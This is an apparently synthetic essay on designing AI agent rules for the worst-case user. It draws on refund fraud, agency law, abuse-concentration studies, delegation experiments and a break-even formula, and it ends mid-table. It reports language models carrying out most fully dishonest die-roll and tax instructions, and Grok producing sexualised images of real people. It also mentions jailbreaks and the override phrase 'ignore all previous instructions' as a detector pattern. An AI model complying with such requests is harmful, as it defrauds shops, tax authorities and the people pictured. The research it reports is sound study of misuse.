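# Designing AI agent norms for the worst-case user rather than the typical one

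## What does it mean to design an agent for its worst-case principal?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for people, such as filling in forms, sending messages, making purchases, and writing and running code. A single agent product may serve millions of users under one set of rules. Most of them want ordinary, lawful help, but a few will use the agent to take as much as they can from others. Designing an agent's norms for the worst-case user means deciding how it behaves for everyone based on what those few would do with it. The opposite approach starts from the ordinary user and accepts some abuse in order to keep the agent useful, and most real systems fall between the two.

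An agent might write and file refund claims for shoppers. A shopper describes what went wrong with an order and uploads a photo. The agent looks up the retailer's policy, drafts the claim, submits it and answers the follow-up questions. Most users have a real problem, such as a broken kettle or a parcel that never came. One user has no complaint and tells the agent to file three hundred claims across forty shops, each with a different invented defect. The agent's persistence is as effective for his false claims as it is for the honest ones.

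A man in Hunan, China, ran a smaller version of this scheme. 肖 (2026) reported in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, that he used AI to fake photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the fruit, which was sound. A court convicted him of fraud. He was exploiting a "refund-only" rule, which lets buyers get their money back without returning the goods. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told 肖 that the rule exists to make it easy for consumers to complain, and that some platforms had favored buyers so heavily on proof and review that they left room for abuse. In another case, a clothing seller noticed that a buyer's photo of a cut-up garment looked synthetic. The buyer backed down but applied again the next day, and the platform granted the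 refund even though the seller had refused it.

Honest shoppers want easy refunds, but they also pay for other people's fraudulent ones. WSB-TV's *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay* (2026) reports that return fraud and abuse cost US retailers billions of dollars a year and are likely to lead to higher prices and stricter return policies for everyone else.

### Principals, norms and third parties

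A *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here usually the user. An *agent norm* is a standing rule or disposition that determines what an AI agent will do for its principals, such as "file a claim only on facts the user has supplied". The *typical principal* is the ordinary user, with lawful aims and moderate demands. The *worst-case principal* is the user who would exploit the agent as far as its norms allow, at others' expense.

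That last definition depends on the agent's norms. If the refund agent will file any claim, the worst-case principal submits three hundred invented ones; if it requires a receipt, he submits as many as he can forge receipts for. The definition also doesn't imply that such people are common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 sampled conversations with Claude models, or one in 50,000, contained requests that broke the company's election rules, though the share surely differs where there is money to take.

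The word "principal" comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually picture two parties, the agent and whoever gives it a goal, while agency law includes a third, the outsider with whom the agent deals. The law protects outsiders because most would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains from those dealings and avoid responsibility for the harm. In the refund case, the outsider is the shop, which has good reason to refuse both the kettle owner's agent and the fraudster's if it cannot tell them apart.

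However, the legal vocabulary fits AI only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the standard American restatement of agency law, under which a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and counts as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the man with three hundred claims used a tool to file them himself.

### An answer is a policy

A model can use only what it observes in the current interaction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The model will therefore treat two people who present the same evidence the same way, whatever each of them intends.

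Let *x* be everything the agent can see when it responds: the message, the conversation so far, and any available account history. A norm is then a function from *x* to an action. (The agent may choose its action with some randomness, but the odds are the same for everyone who presents *x*.) Choosing an action for *x* therefore means choosing it for everyone who presents *x*, and the consequences are the sum of what all of them do with the result.

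Suppose 1,000 people send the refund agent the same message about a kettle with a cracked base, and ten of them are lying. The agent cannot tell which ten. If it files all the claims, it assists ten frauds, and if it declines them all, it produces 990 *false positives*, legitimate requests treated as abusive. Researchers call this *over-refusal* when a model does the declining. Which outcome is worse depends on how serious the harms are as well as how many people are affected.

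The group of senders changes with the message, though. Hardly anyone with a real complaint asks for three hundred invented defects, so declining that request affects almost no honest users. The decision depends on the share of abusers among the people who send *x*, which may be far from the *base rate*, the share of users or requests that are abusive before any check is made. Designing for the worst case therefore requires the designer to ask who else would send each message, but it doesn't require the agent to treat every customer as a crook.

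Some published rules for models already contain this idea. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on several properties, including offensive risk, benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users would be expected to send such a request. The last property describes a population of senders, so a model can't determine it by examining one sender, however closely. It matters most for *dual-use requests*, which are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why.

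Senders also adapt to an agent's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, forbids political persuasion tailored to an individual. In one of its examples, a parent of two young daughters who is leaning toward Candidate X wants to test that view and asks the model to change it. The model should offer general arguments instead of tailored ones, even though the request looks harmless, because the document notes that a manipulator could otherwise get around the rule by posing as his target. The sincere parent gets a slightly less useful answer so that a campaign worker can't get tailored messages by posing as each voter on a list.

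Elsewhere the same document gives less weight to that kind of user. It has the model calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius for someone who simply asks, but refuse if the person says they want to build one, on the grounds that helping would then implicitly endorse the plan. This rule stops only people who admit their intent, and anyone who has read it will leave the admission out. That does little harm here because the formula is in every geometry textbook, but a similar rule would do a poor job of protecting information that is hard to find.

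### Hume's knave and Holmes's bad man

People were designing for the worst participant long before computing. Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* cites an established maxim among political writers that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The aim was to arrange a constitution's checks so that even a greedy man would serve the public. Alexander Hamilton later adopted the maxim from Hume and, like him, called it "just".

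Hume accepted the maxim but thought it false as a description of people, and he found it strange that "a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained the difference by arguing that people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves it. Under majority voting, once self-interest moves more than half of a senate, the whole body acts as if it had no honest member.

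This argument does not apply directly to users of an AI agent. They mostly act alone and in private, where Hume expected people to be more honest, and they don't vote, so a dishonest minority can't make the kettle owner's claim fraudulent. The case for assuming knavery has to rest instead on the fact that an agent lets one person do the work of hundreds, so the harm can be out of proportion to the number of knaves. Where the harm is proportionate and each knave does only a little damage, Hume's reasoning doesn't justify burdening everyone.

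His essay is also less severe than the maxim suggests. He observed that the House of Commons had enough power to take over the rest of the government but did not. He credited this to the offices and honours the Crown could hand out, together with "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so his own example of a sound arrangement relied partly on members who were not knaves.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used a similar figure for a different purpose. In *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture, he argued that to know the law and nothing else, "you must look at it as a ...", who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law the deposit of a people's moral life, and used the bad man's view only to see what a legal rule amounts to in practice.

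A good way to audit agent norms is to read them as a bad man would, caring only about what happens to him if he breaks them. Suppose a refund service threatens to suspend anyone who files a false claim. An honest customer takes this as a prohibition, but the bad man considers only the penalty, and if he can open a new account in two minutes, suspension delays him by just two minutes. Similarly, a refusal doesn't stop him if the agent gives way when he rephrases the request.

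Designing for the worst-case principal is incomplete as a guide to writing norms. *Non-Representational Jurisprudence* (Rodes, 1997) identifies the same gap in Holmes's advice to lawyers, which leaves out the many clients who want to obey the law. The refund agent also serves people who want to follow the rules. A customer unsure whether a scratch counts as a defect needs the agent to explain the rule and help her stay within it, and a norm written only as a barrier doesn't help her.

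### Where a norm can sit

A designer who wants to stop the three hundred claims has several places to put the rule. The model's developer can train it to refuse to invent facts. The company running the service can add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks wrong. It can also set account rules, such as a daily cap on filings, or prohibit the practice in the contract that users accept. Legislators and courts can penalize the act itself, as happened in Hunan.

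Different information is available at each of these places. A model reading one conversation has only one plausible claim to assess, while a monitoring system that compares accounts may find the same photo forty times. OpenAI divides the work partly on this basis. Its usage policies ban spam and scams, but it leaves them mainly to controls outside the model, because the misuse happens after the model has written the text. OpenAI also relies partly on contract. The model is to assume that users have the rights to material they paste in, since the terms of use forbid infringing anyone's rights. Those terms would deter Holmes's bad man only if he expected a penalty for breaking them.

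Even within trained behaviour, not every rule need be designed for the worst case. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. It imposes hard rules that might limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks they are necessary across the whole range of users. Defaults are the model's best guess at what someone wants when they haven't specified it, so they reflect what the typical principal wants.

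Developers can also build legal rules into the agent itself, in addition to the laws that bind its user. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note that people already use computers to commit crimes and civil wrongs, and they expect agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. They want developers to design agents that obey human laws. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe warned against "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break the law for a principal. The refund agent that makes up defects on request is a minor example. The proposal is still at an early stage, and in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following agents only "plausibly desirable".

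### Four instruments

The main ways of dealing with worst-case principals differ in how much they let the agent know about the person it serves, that is, in what they add to *x* in the notation above.

A *uniform restriction* is a limit that applies to every principal. For example, the same limit of five claims a day might apply to both the kettle owner and the fraudster.

*Adaptive trust* means widening or narrowing permissions based on signals about the user, session or request. For example, a service accepts ordinary claims without extra proof, but the twentieth claim in an hour triggers a *step-up check*, in which the service requires extra proof only because the request looks risky.

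*Reputation* is a record of past conduct that affects what a user may do next. Its obvious weakness is that a user can escape the record by opening a new account. Wang Jialin, a Beijing lawyer, told 肖 that refund fraudsters can do this when their only penalty is a ban. A determined fraudster may also run many accounts at once, which security researchers call *Sybil accounts*.

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, which take their name from banking, establish who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before or during service. They make it harder for cheaters to start afresh, but they also require some effort and loss of privacy from people who were never going to cheat.

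Designers can combine these approaches. Wu's proposal for the Chinese platforms uses adaptive trust with some reputation. Software would handle ordinary small claims, while claims from frequent refunders, new accounts and large orders would go to a human reviewer, who would compare the shipping video, the original product pictures and the delivery records.

### Three kinds of exploitation

Which instrument fits depends on what the worst-case principal is after, and "misuse" covers at least three quite different things.

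One worst case is a single severe act, such as getting help with a biological weapon. One success may cause all the harm, and nobody can reverse it. A record of past conduct is of limited use against someone who needs to act only once, and the threat of losing his account won't deter him. Any protection therefore has to work before the agent answers.

Many small frauds pose nearly the opposite problem. The Hunan orders came to roughly 160 yuan each, and a shop can survive ten bad claims. The damage comes from repetition, which also leaves evidence, so a platform that misses the first few claims can still catch the pattern, recover money and call the police. Checks that would miss far too many cases to be safe for weapons may be adequate for refunds.

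The remaining kind uses only accurate statements and legal acts. A user has the agent file every records request, appeal and objection that the rules permit, until the receiving office can do nothing else. A filter for false statements won't catch this, and an agent trained to obey the law has no reason to stop. The same overload can happen without a worst-case principal, since a thousand people whose agents each file one well-founded appeal create about as much work for the office as one person filing a thousand.

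## How many principals exploit delegation, and is that share fixed?

How strict an agent's rules need to be depends partly on how many of its users would abuse it. No one seems to have published a count for agents that file claims or make purchases. The nearest evidence comes from social networks and chatbots, where researchers have counted the people who cause harm and how often each does so. A small group usually causes a large part of the harm. In delegation experiments, however, the number of people who cheat depends heavily on how the agent takes its instructions.

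### How concentrated is abuse?

The best-known figures come from Twitter. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 accounts to American voter registration records and collected their posts from August to early December 2016. They counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that looked like a news outlet but lacked a news outlet's editorial checks. Only 0.1% of the accounts posted 79.8% of these links. That 0.1% is about sixteen people, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

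*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024), a later study with a far larger panel, followed 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the fake-news links. The paper defines supersharers as the heaviest sharers who together reached 80%, so the finding is how few people it took. The average supersharer was 58 years old, and 59% were women. At most 7.1% looked like bots. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, apparently made by hand, which is a lot of work that an agent could take over.

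Supersharers may not be worst-case principals in the strict sense. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could not tell whether the supersharers meant to mislead anyone or saw themselves as activists. But the volume of their posts matters to someone setting limits, whatever their motive. Grinberg and colleagues simulated a cap of twenty political links a day and found that it would remove 32% of the fake-news content while affecting only 1% of what everyone outside the supersharer group posted. About two-thirds of the fake-news content would remain, because much of what heavy sharers post fits under the limit.

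*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides similar data for an AI system, the Grok chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter). Users can publicly reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to edit it, and some ask for sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The researchers collected about two million public Grok conversations in February and March 2026 and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive, and human reviewers confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed.

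Those cases came from 839 of the 19,998 accounts that had asked for an image, or 4.2%. The nine most active accounts produced a fifth of the confirmed cases, and the 170 accounts with more than one case produced 56%. But most of the accounts, 669 in all, had only one case each, so the abuse was not limited to a few obsessive users.

The same numbers give a rough idea of what bans could achieve. If X had removed every account after its first confirmed case, and nobody had come back under a new name, 687 of the cases, or 45%, would have been prevented. The 839 first cases would still have happened, so the bans would have come too late for the people pictured in them. A sample includes only part of what each account does, so some of the apparent one-off users were probably repeat offenders, and bans would have prevented a larger share than 45%.

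The 4.2% is also much higher than the one conversation in 50,000 that broke Anthropic's election rules. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they cover different kinds of abuse on different products, and one counts accounts while the other counts conversations. Still, some of the gap may come from how easy Grok made the abuse. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that making and sharing such an image used to take: finding a suitable tool, getting photos of the target, generating the picture in private and posting it. On X, all of this took one public reply. Many people who tried it once might never have looked for a dedicated tool.

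### Counting messages instead of people

Most companies see flagged messages before they know who the offenders are, and counting flags can badly overstate the problem. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured how often people mistreat chatbots. They counted insults, threats and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. They used 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023, mostly on a site where visitors test and compare chatbots.

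Researchers ran two detectors over 1.5 million user messages. One looked for set word patterns, such as second-person insults or instructions to ignore all previous instructions. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags many kinds of harmful content. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of the messages, but the researchers' corrected estimate of mistreatment is only 0.90%.

The correction has two steps. The moderation classifier also flags sexual, violent and self-harm content, much of which has nothing to do with attacking the chatbot. Keeping only its harassment and hate flags lowers the combined figure to 3.00%. The researchers then had an AI judge read samples of the flagged messages to see how many were real cases, and one of them re-checked some of its verdicts. Multiplying each group of messages by its share of real cases gives approximately the published result:

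| Flagged by | Messages | Share that were real cases | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Both detectors | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| Harassment and hate flags only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Total | 44,999 | 30% | 13,500 |

About 13,500 out of 1.5 million is 0.90%. The moderation flags did worst because most of the flagged messages asked the model to write something toxic, such as a racist joke, rather than attacking the model itself. Those requests are false alarms for a study of how people treat chatbots, but a company worried about harm to third parties might care about them more than about the insults.

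The correction also leaves out cases that both detectors missed, since it only removes false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four real cases. That sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but four misses in 29 messages mean the true figure could be well above 0.90%.

The dataset has no user identifiers, so it can't show whether a few people sent most of the abuse. It does show that harassment varied by chatbot, from 0.54% of conversations for the least abused model to 7.21% for the most abused. Most of that difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models differed mainly in the users they attracted, although testers may also have brought different prompts to different models. If they are right, a service's base rate of abuse depends partly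 on its reputation, and a product known for having few limits will probably attract a disproportionate share of users who want no limits.

Some of the hostility developed during the conversation. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults and similar hostility rose from 0.53% of messages at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth. Jailbreaks and other pressure on the model were most common in the opening message, which suggests that people had prepared them beforehand. Hostile messages were also more common after the model had refused something or apologised. The researchers don't claim that one caused the other, since the requests that the model refuses may come from people who were already hostile.

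### How an interface can turn honest people into cheats

If a product's reputation affects who uses it, its design may also affect how those users behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of design in thirteen experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

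The main task was a standard test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports a number and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns about 35 cents on average, while someone who reports a six every time earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier studies found that cheating on this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

The first study randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them and differed only in how they instructed it.

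| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

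In the second study, 801 people could choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half delegated regardless of the interface they had, although the researchers had expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more people. Those who delegated were about as honest as the corresponding groups in the first study. The researchers also hadn't expected the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Because the first study gave nobody a choice, dishonest people seeking out the dial can't explain its results.

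Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that most people dislike thinking of themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly told a lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit has only expressed a preference, which the machine satisfies by misreporting. Some of these participants may not have realised what the machine would do. The results held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial so that both referred to profit, but this doesn't show what people thought a middle setting meant. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for those who cheated as much as they could, whom the Max Planck Institute for Human Development puts at between a third and a half.

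Out of 1,000 people like these participants, about 50 would cheat when reporting for themselves, and about 850 would cheat with the dial. The additional 800 are typical principals who would have behaved honestly if the interface had made them state the lie. A designer who assumes a fixed share of bad users therefore overlooks that the design partly determines that share.

The refund agent's designer faces the same choice. A checkbox for "get me as much money back as possible" works like the dial, since it lets customers profit from an invented defect without describing one. A form that asks what was wrong with the kettle works more like the rules, because a dishonest customer has to make up the defect himself.

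This evidence is consistent with the findings on concentration once we account for the scale of the cheating. Participants in the die-roll task could gain about 25 cents, and they didn't have to open forty accounts to do it. A better interface will probably reduce the number of people who cheat a little when it is easy. It is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to type out three hundred invented claims. The Grok accounts included both kinds of people, with 669 that appeared once and nine that appeared repeatedly.

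### What people ask for, and what agents agree to

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, which falls somewhere between writing a rule and setting a dial. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. Independent human raters put the figure at 40%.

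People did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, but the machines were more likely to comply. The researchers recruited another 975 people to act as human agents and paid them to follow instructions. Both kinds of agent almost always obeyed honest instructions. When told to cheat fully, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Many of the humans gave up money to stay honest. The result held when the researchers gave machines the instructions written for humans, and humans those written for machines.

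The fourth study used taxes because a die roll has no obvious victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. The gap is small but statistically significant, and a loss of two percentage points would matter to a real tax authority. Both kinds of agent were more reluctant to cheat than in the die-roll task, with 26% of humans and 61% of machines carrying out fully dishonest instructions.

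A person who wanted to cheat on a large scale used to need helpers, some of whom would refuse. An agent that always complies removes that obstacle, so the same number of dishonest principals can do more damage. Köbis and colleagues add that easy delegation would increase the total amount of cheating even if people asked for it at the same rate as before, because they would delegate more tasks.

The researchers also tested three warnings meant to make the models refuse: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each warning in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. Without any warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out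 98%. (The GPT-4 figure differs from the earlier 93% because of how the researchers sampled the instructions.) Warnings generally reduced compliance, and the flat ban at the end of the user's message worked best in both the die-roll and the tax task. In the tax task, stating in the system prompt that a particular act was dishonest had no clear effect.

This result is hard for developers to apply. They can automatically add a sentence to every user's message, but they have to know in advance what kind of cheating to ban, and a rule about die rolls doesn't prevent cheating that involves taxes or broken kettles. The general reminder would be much easier to use everywhere, but it was less effective.

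All four models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before those in use at the end of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on newer ones. The compliance rates are therefore poor evidence about current agents. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and responded best to the warnings. The first two studies should stay relevant longer because they measured what people ask a machine to do, and that doesn't depend on which model carries it out.

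*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other experiments, which found that delegation can improve behaviour. In one, people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In others, groups had to raise a shared sum or risk losing money, and they reached the target more often when their members delegated the decisions. A likely reason is that the agent commits its user to a plan, so the user can't change course in anger after a bad round.

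The incentives differed, though, because members of those groups gained when the group reached its target, whereas people doing the die-roll task could earn more only by lying. Delegation seems to make dishonesty easier when lying is profitable and the instructions can stay vague, both of which are common in refund claims, but it doesn't make people dishonest in general.

### Do strict rules make people behave worse?

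Some economists argue that tightening the rules can backfire. Under Hume's maxim, designers treat everyone as a knave. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the economist Bruno Frey replied that people who see that they are treated as knaves become less willing to behave well on their own. If this happens with AI agents, norms written for the worst-case principal could increase the number of principals who exploit delegation.

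The most famous evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes an experiment in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten centres for twenty weeks. After the fourth week, six of the centres began to charge parents a small fine for arriving at least ten minutes late. Lateness eventually rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy, and they began to think like Holmes's bad man. However, the fine was low, and the experiment didn't test a heavy one.

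Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested control without money penalties in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player had 120 points and could give some of them to a second player, who received double. The second player could first impose a low minimum or leave the choice free. In the main version, where the minimum was 10 points, givers gave less on average when the second player imposed it. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants in *Hidden costs of control* (2012). They confirmed that some people give less when someone controls them, but the loss was usually too small to cancel out the gains from control.

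This is a reason to choose controls carefully, but hardly a reason to give them up. In the Falk and Kosfeld game, the control came from another participant, who had visibly decided not to trust the giver. A limit that applies to every customer of a refund service is less personal, and people may resent it less. Someone with a broken kettle may be annoyed at having to upload a receipt, but that seems unlikely to make her file a false claim. The day-care result is better read as a warning against small penalties, such as a fee for each rejected claim, which customers could come to regard as the price of trying a false one.

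The delegation experiments also suggest that an agent can be strict without accusing anyone. Asking participants to state a rule for each roll did not threaten or monitor them, yet far more of them stayed honest than with the dial. Similarly, a refund agent can ask for the facts before it drafts anything without implying that the customer is dishonest.

### An honest agent among selfish ones

Frey was concerned about how rules change individuals. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (November 2026), Ao and Wu present a model in which cooperative people become rarer even though no individual's character changes. The model is purely theoretical, but it describes a problem that a well-behaved agent could create for its own users.

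In the model, people meet in pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two cooperators get 3 each and two cheaters get 1 each. If only one person cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. They would rather cooperate with a cooperator, which is worth 6 to them, than cheat one for 5, but they don't want to be the only one cooperating. Nobody can see which type the other person is.

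Write *T* for the payoff from cheating a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual cheating, *S* for being cheated and *b* for the extra satisfaction. A conditional cooperator will cooperate only if she thinks the chance of meeting cooperation is at least

(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*),

which is one half in the example. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, all of them play safe, everyone cheats and everyone gets 1.

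Now people can choose between two AI agents to act for them. The "moral" agent can only cooperate. The other leaves the choice to its user. Each side can see which agent the other has. A conditional cooperator who picks the moral agent no longer has to convince anyone of her good intentions, and others like her respond by cooperating. Some of them will adopt the moral agent as long as their share of the population is above

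(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *S*),

which is one sixth in the example. Between one sixth and one half, the agent therefore produces cooperation that could not have happened without it.

But selfish people can see the moral agent too. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the formulas imply that 60% of them adopt the moral agent. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.16 on average, and selfish people earn 1.80. Both groups would otherwise have earned 1, but selfish people gain much more because they can cheat anyone whose agent can't cheat back.

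Ao and Wu assume that types with higher earnings slowly become more common, as in models of evolution. The conditional cooperators' share therefore falls from a third toward a sixth. As it falls, fewer people want the moral agent, until nobody uses it and everyone is back to cheating and earning 1.

How seriously to take this depends largely on whether earnings determine which attitudes spread. People also learn honesty from parents, religion and law, which the model leaves out. The model also has no timescale, so the decline could take years or generations. Its short-run part is easier to believe because Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other humans and exploited machines they expected to cooperate.

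In this model, the exploiter is the other party to a deal with the moral agent's user. A company that designs for the worst case by restricting only its own agent may therefore mostly restrict honest customers, while selfish ones go elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues found some sign of demand for dishonest agents. When participants in a supplementary study could choose an agent by its record of past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If nobody could get an unrestricted agent, everyone in the model would cooperate and earn 3, and selfish people would have no advantage.

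Two variations of the model give slightly odd results. If people can't always see which agent the other side is using, the moral agent is less useful, but the share of conditional cooperators also stops falling sooner. With an 80% chance of seeing the agent, the share would level off at about 21% instead of 17%. If the moral agent's restriction occasionally fails, giving its user a chance to cheat, the agent stays attractive for longer, so the share falls further. With a 10% failure rate, it would level off at about 15.5%.

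In a third variation, Ao and Wu let people refuse to deal with anyone after seeing that person's agent. In one stable outcome, everyone uses the moral agent, including the selfish, because nobody will deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn 3 and the decline stops. In other possible outcomes, the selfish still earn more. Refusal also works only if people can check what the other side's agent is unable to do. Under the emerging Agent2Agent Protocol, agents publish a card with their identity, provider and capabilities, but the card doesn't yet certify any limits on their behaviour. A shop that wanted to accept claims only from agents that cannot invent defects would have to trust the provider's word.

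## When should a rare abuser set the rule for everyone?

A few abusers justify a strict rule when the harm they would do with the agent's help outweighs what everyone else would lose without it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, asks the model to make this comparison by imagining 1,000 users sending the same message. Anthropic wants the model to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It considers other tasks fine even if most people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to other users is large.

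### The break-even share

Anthropic leaves the weighing to the model's judgement, but the basic sum is short. Let *p* be the share of requests that are abusive, *b* the benefit of helping with a legitimate one, and *h* the harm done through an abusive one. Some of that harm would happen anyway, because the abuser would use a search engine or do the work by hand, so let *u* be the fraction that the agent really adds. Refusing everyone gives zero. Helping everyone gives an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*b* per request and an average added harm of *puh*, so helping is better when

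(1 − *p*)*b* > *puh*, which rearranges to *p* < *b* / (*b* + *uh*).

The right-hand side is the break-even share. Setting *b* to 1 expresses harm in units of one honest user's benefit. If *uh* is 999, the break-even share is one in a thousand, because 999 honest users gain 999 in total and the one abuser adds 999 of harm. If *uh* is a million, the share is about one in a million.

The values in this table are invented, but they show how far apart break-even shares can be.

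| Request | *b* | *h* | *u* | *uh* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a refund claim for a cracked kettle | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Say which household chemicals give off dangerous gas when mixed | 1 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Give detailed help with making a virus more contagious | 100 | 10 billion | 0.01 | 100 million | about 1 in a million |

The chemicals question comes from Anthropic, which thinks its model should probably answer because most people who ask are curious or careful and the information is easy to find. Anthropic wants more hesitation over a request for step-by-step instructions for making such gases, even if they are available elsewhere, partly because giving them out freely would be out of character for the model. The formula doesn't include that reason. In the virus example, the break-even share is still tiny even though a vaccine researcher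 gains a hundred times as much as the kettle owner.

Researchers can sometimes measure *u*. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how AI models handle dual-use cybersecurity tasks, compared how often a DeepSeek model could exploit a software flaw with and without a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating the flaw. Among the 27 tasks that scored 4 on the benchmark's risk scale, the proof of concept raised successes from 15 to 26, so about 11 of the 26 successes, or 42%, depended on it. Among the 24 tasks that scored 3, successes rose from 14 to 17, so the figure was 18%. The samples are small, and a human attacker might benefit more or less than DeepSeek did. The benchmark can grade a model against any of five policies, from refusing every proof of concept to supplying them all, instead of setting a single correct threshold for refusal. This makes sense because a bank's security team and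 a public chatbot have very different values of *p* and *b*.

If we know the share of abusive requests but not the harm they do, we can also use the formula to find how much harm would outweigh the benefit of helping everyone. In the study of Grok's image editing, about 3% of the conversations analysed were abusive. At that rate, helping everyone is worthwhile only if the harm Grok adds with each abusive picture is less than about 32 times the benefit of an ordinary edit. A sexualised picture of a real person, posted under her own photo, very probably does more harm than that. But the abusive share must be far higher among requests to undress someone than among requests to add a hat, so this doesn't mean Grok should refuse all image editing.

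### Three ways to choose when the share is uncertain

Suppose *b* is 1, *uh* is 999, and the designer knows only that the abusive share lies between zero and 1.5 per 1,000. The break-even share falls inside that range. The table gives the total result for 1,000 requests. *Regret* is how far a policy's result falls short of the better policy's result, given the true share.

| Policy | No abuse | 1.5 abusive per 1,000 | Worst result | Largest regret |
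|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | +1,000 | −500 | −500 | 500 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

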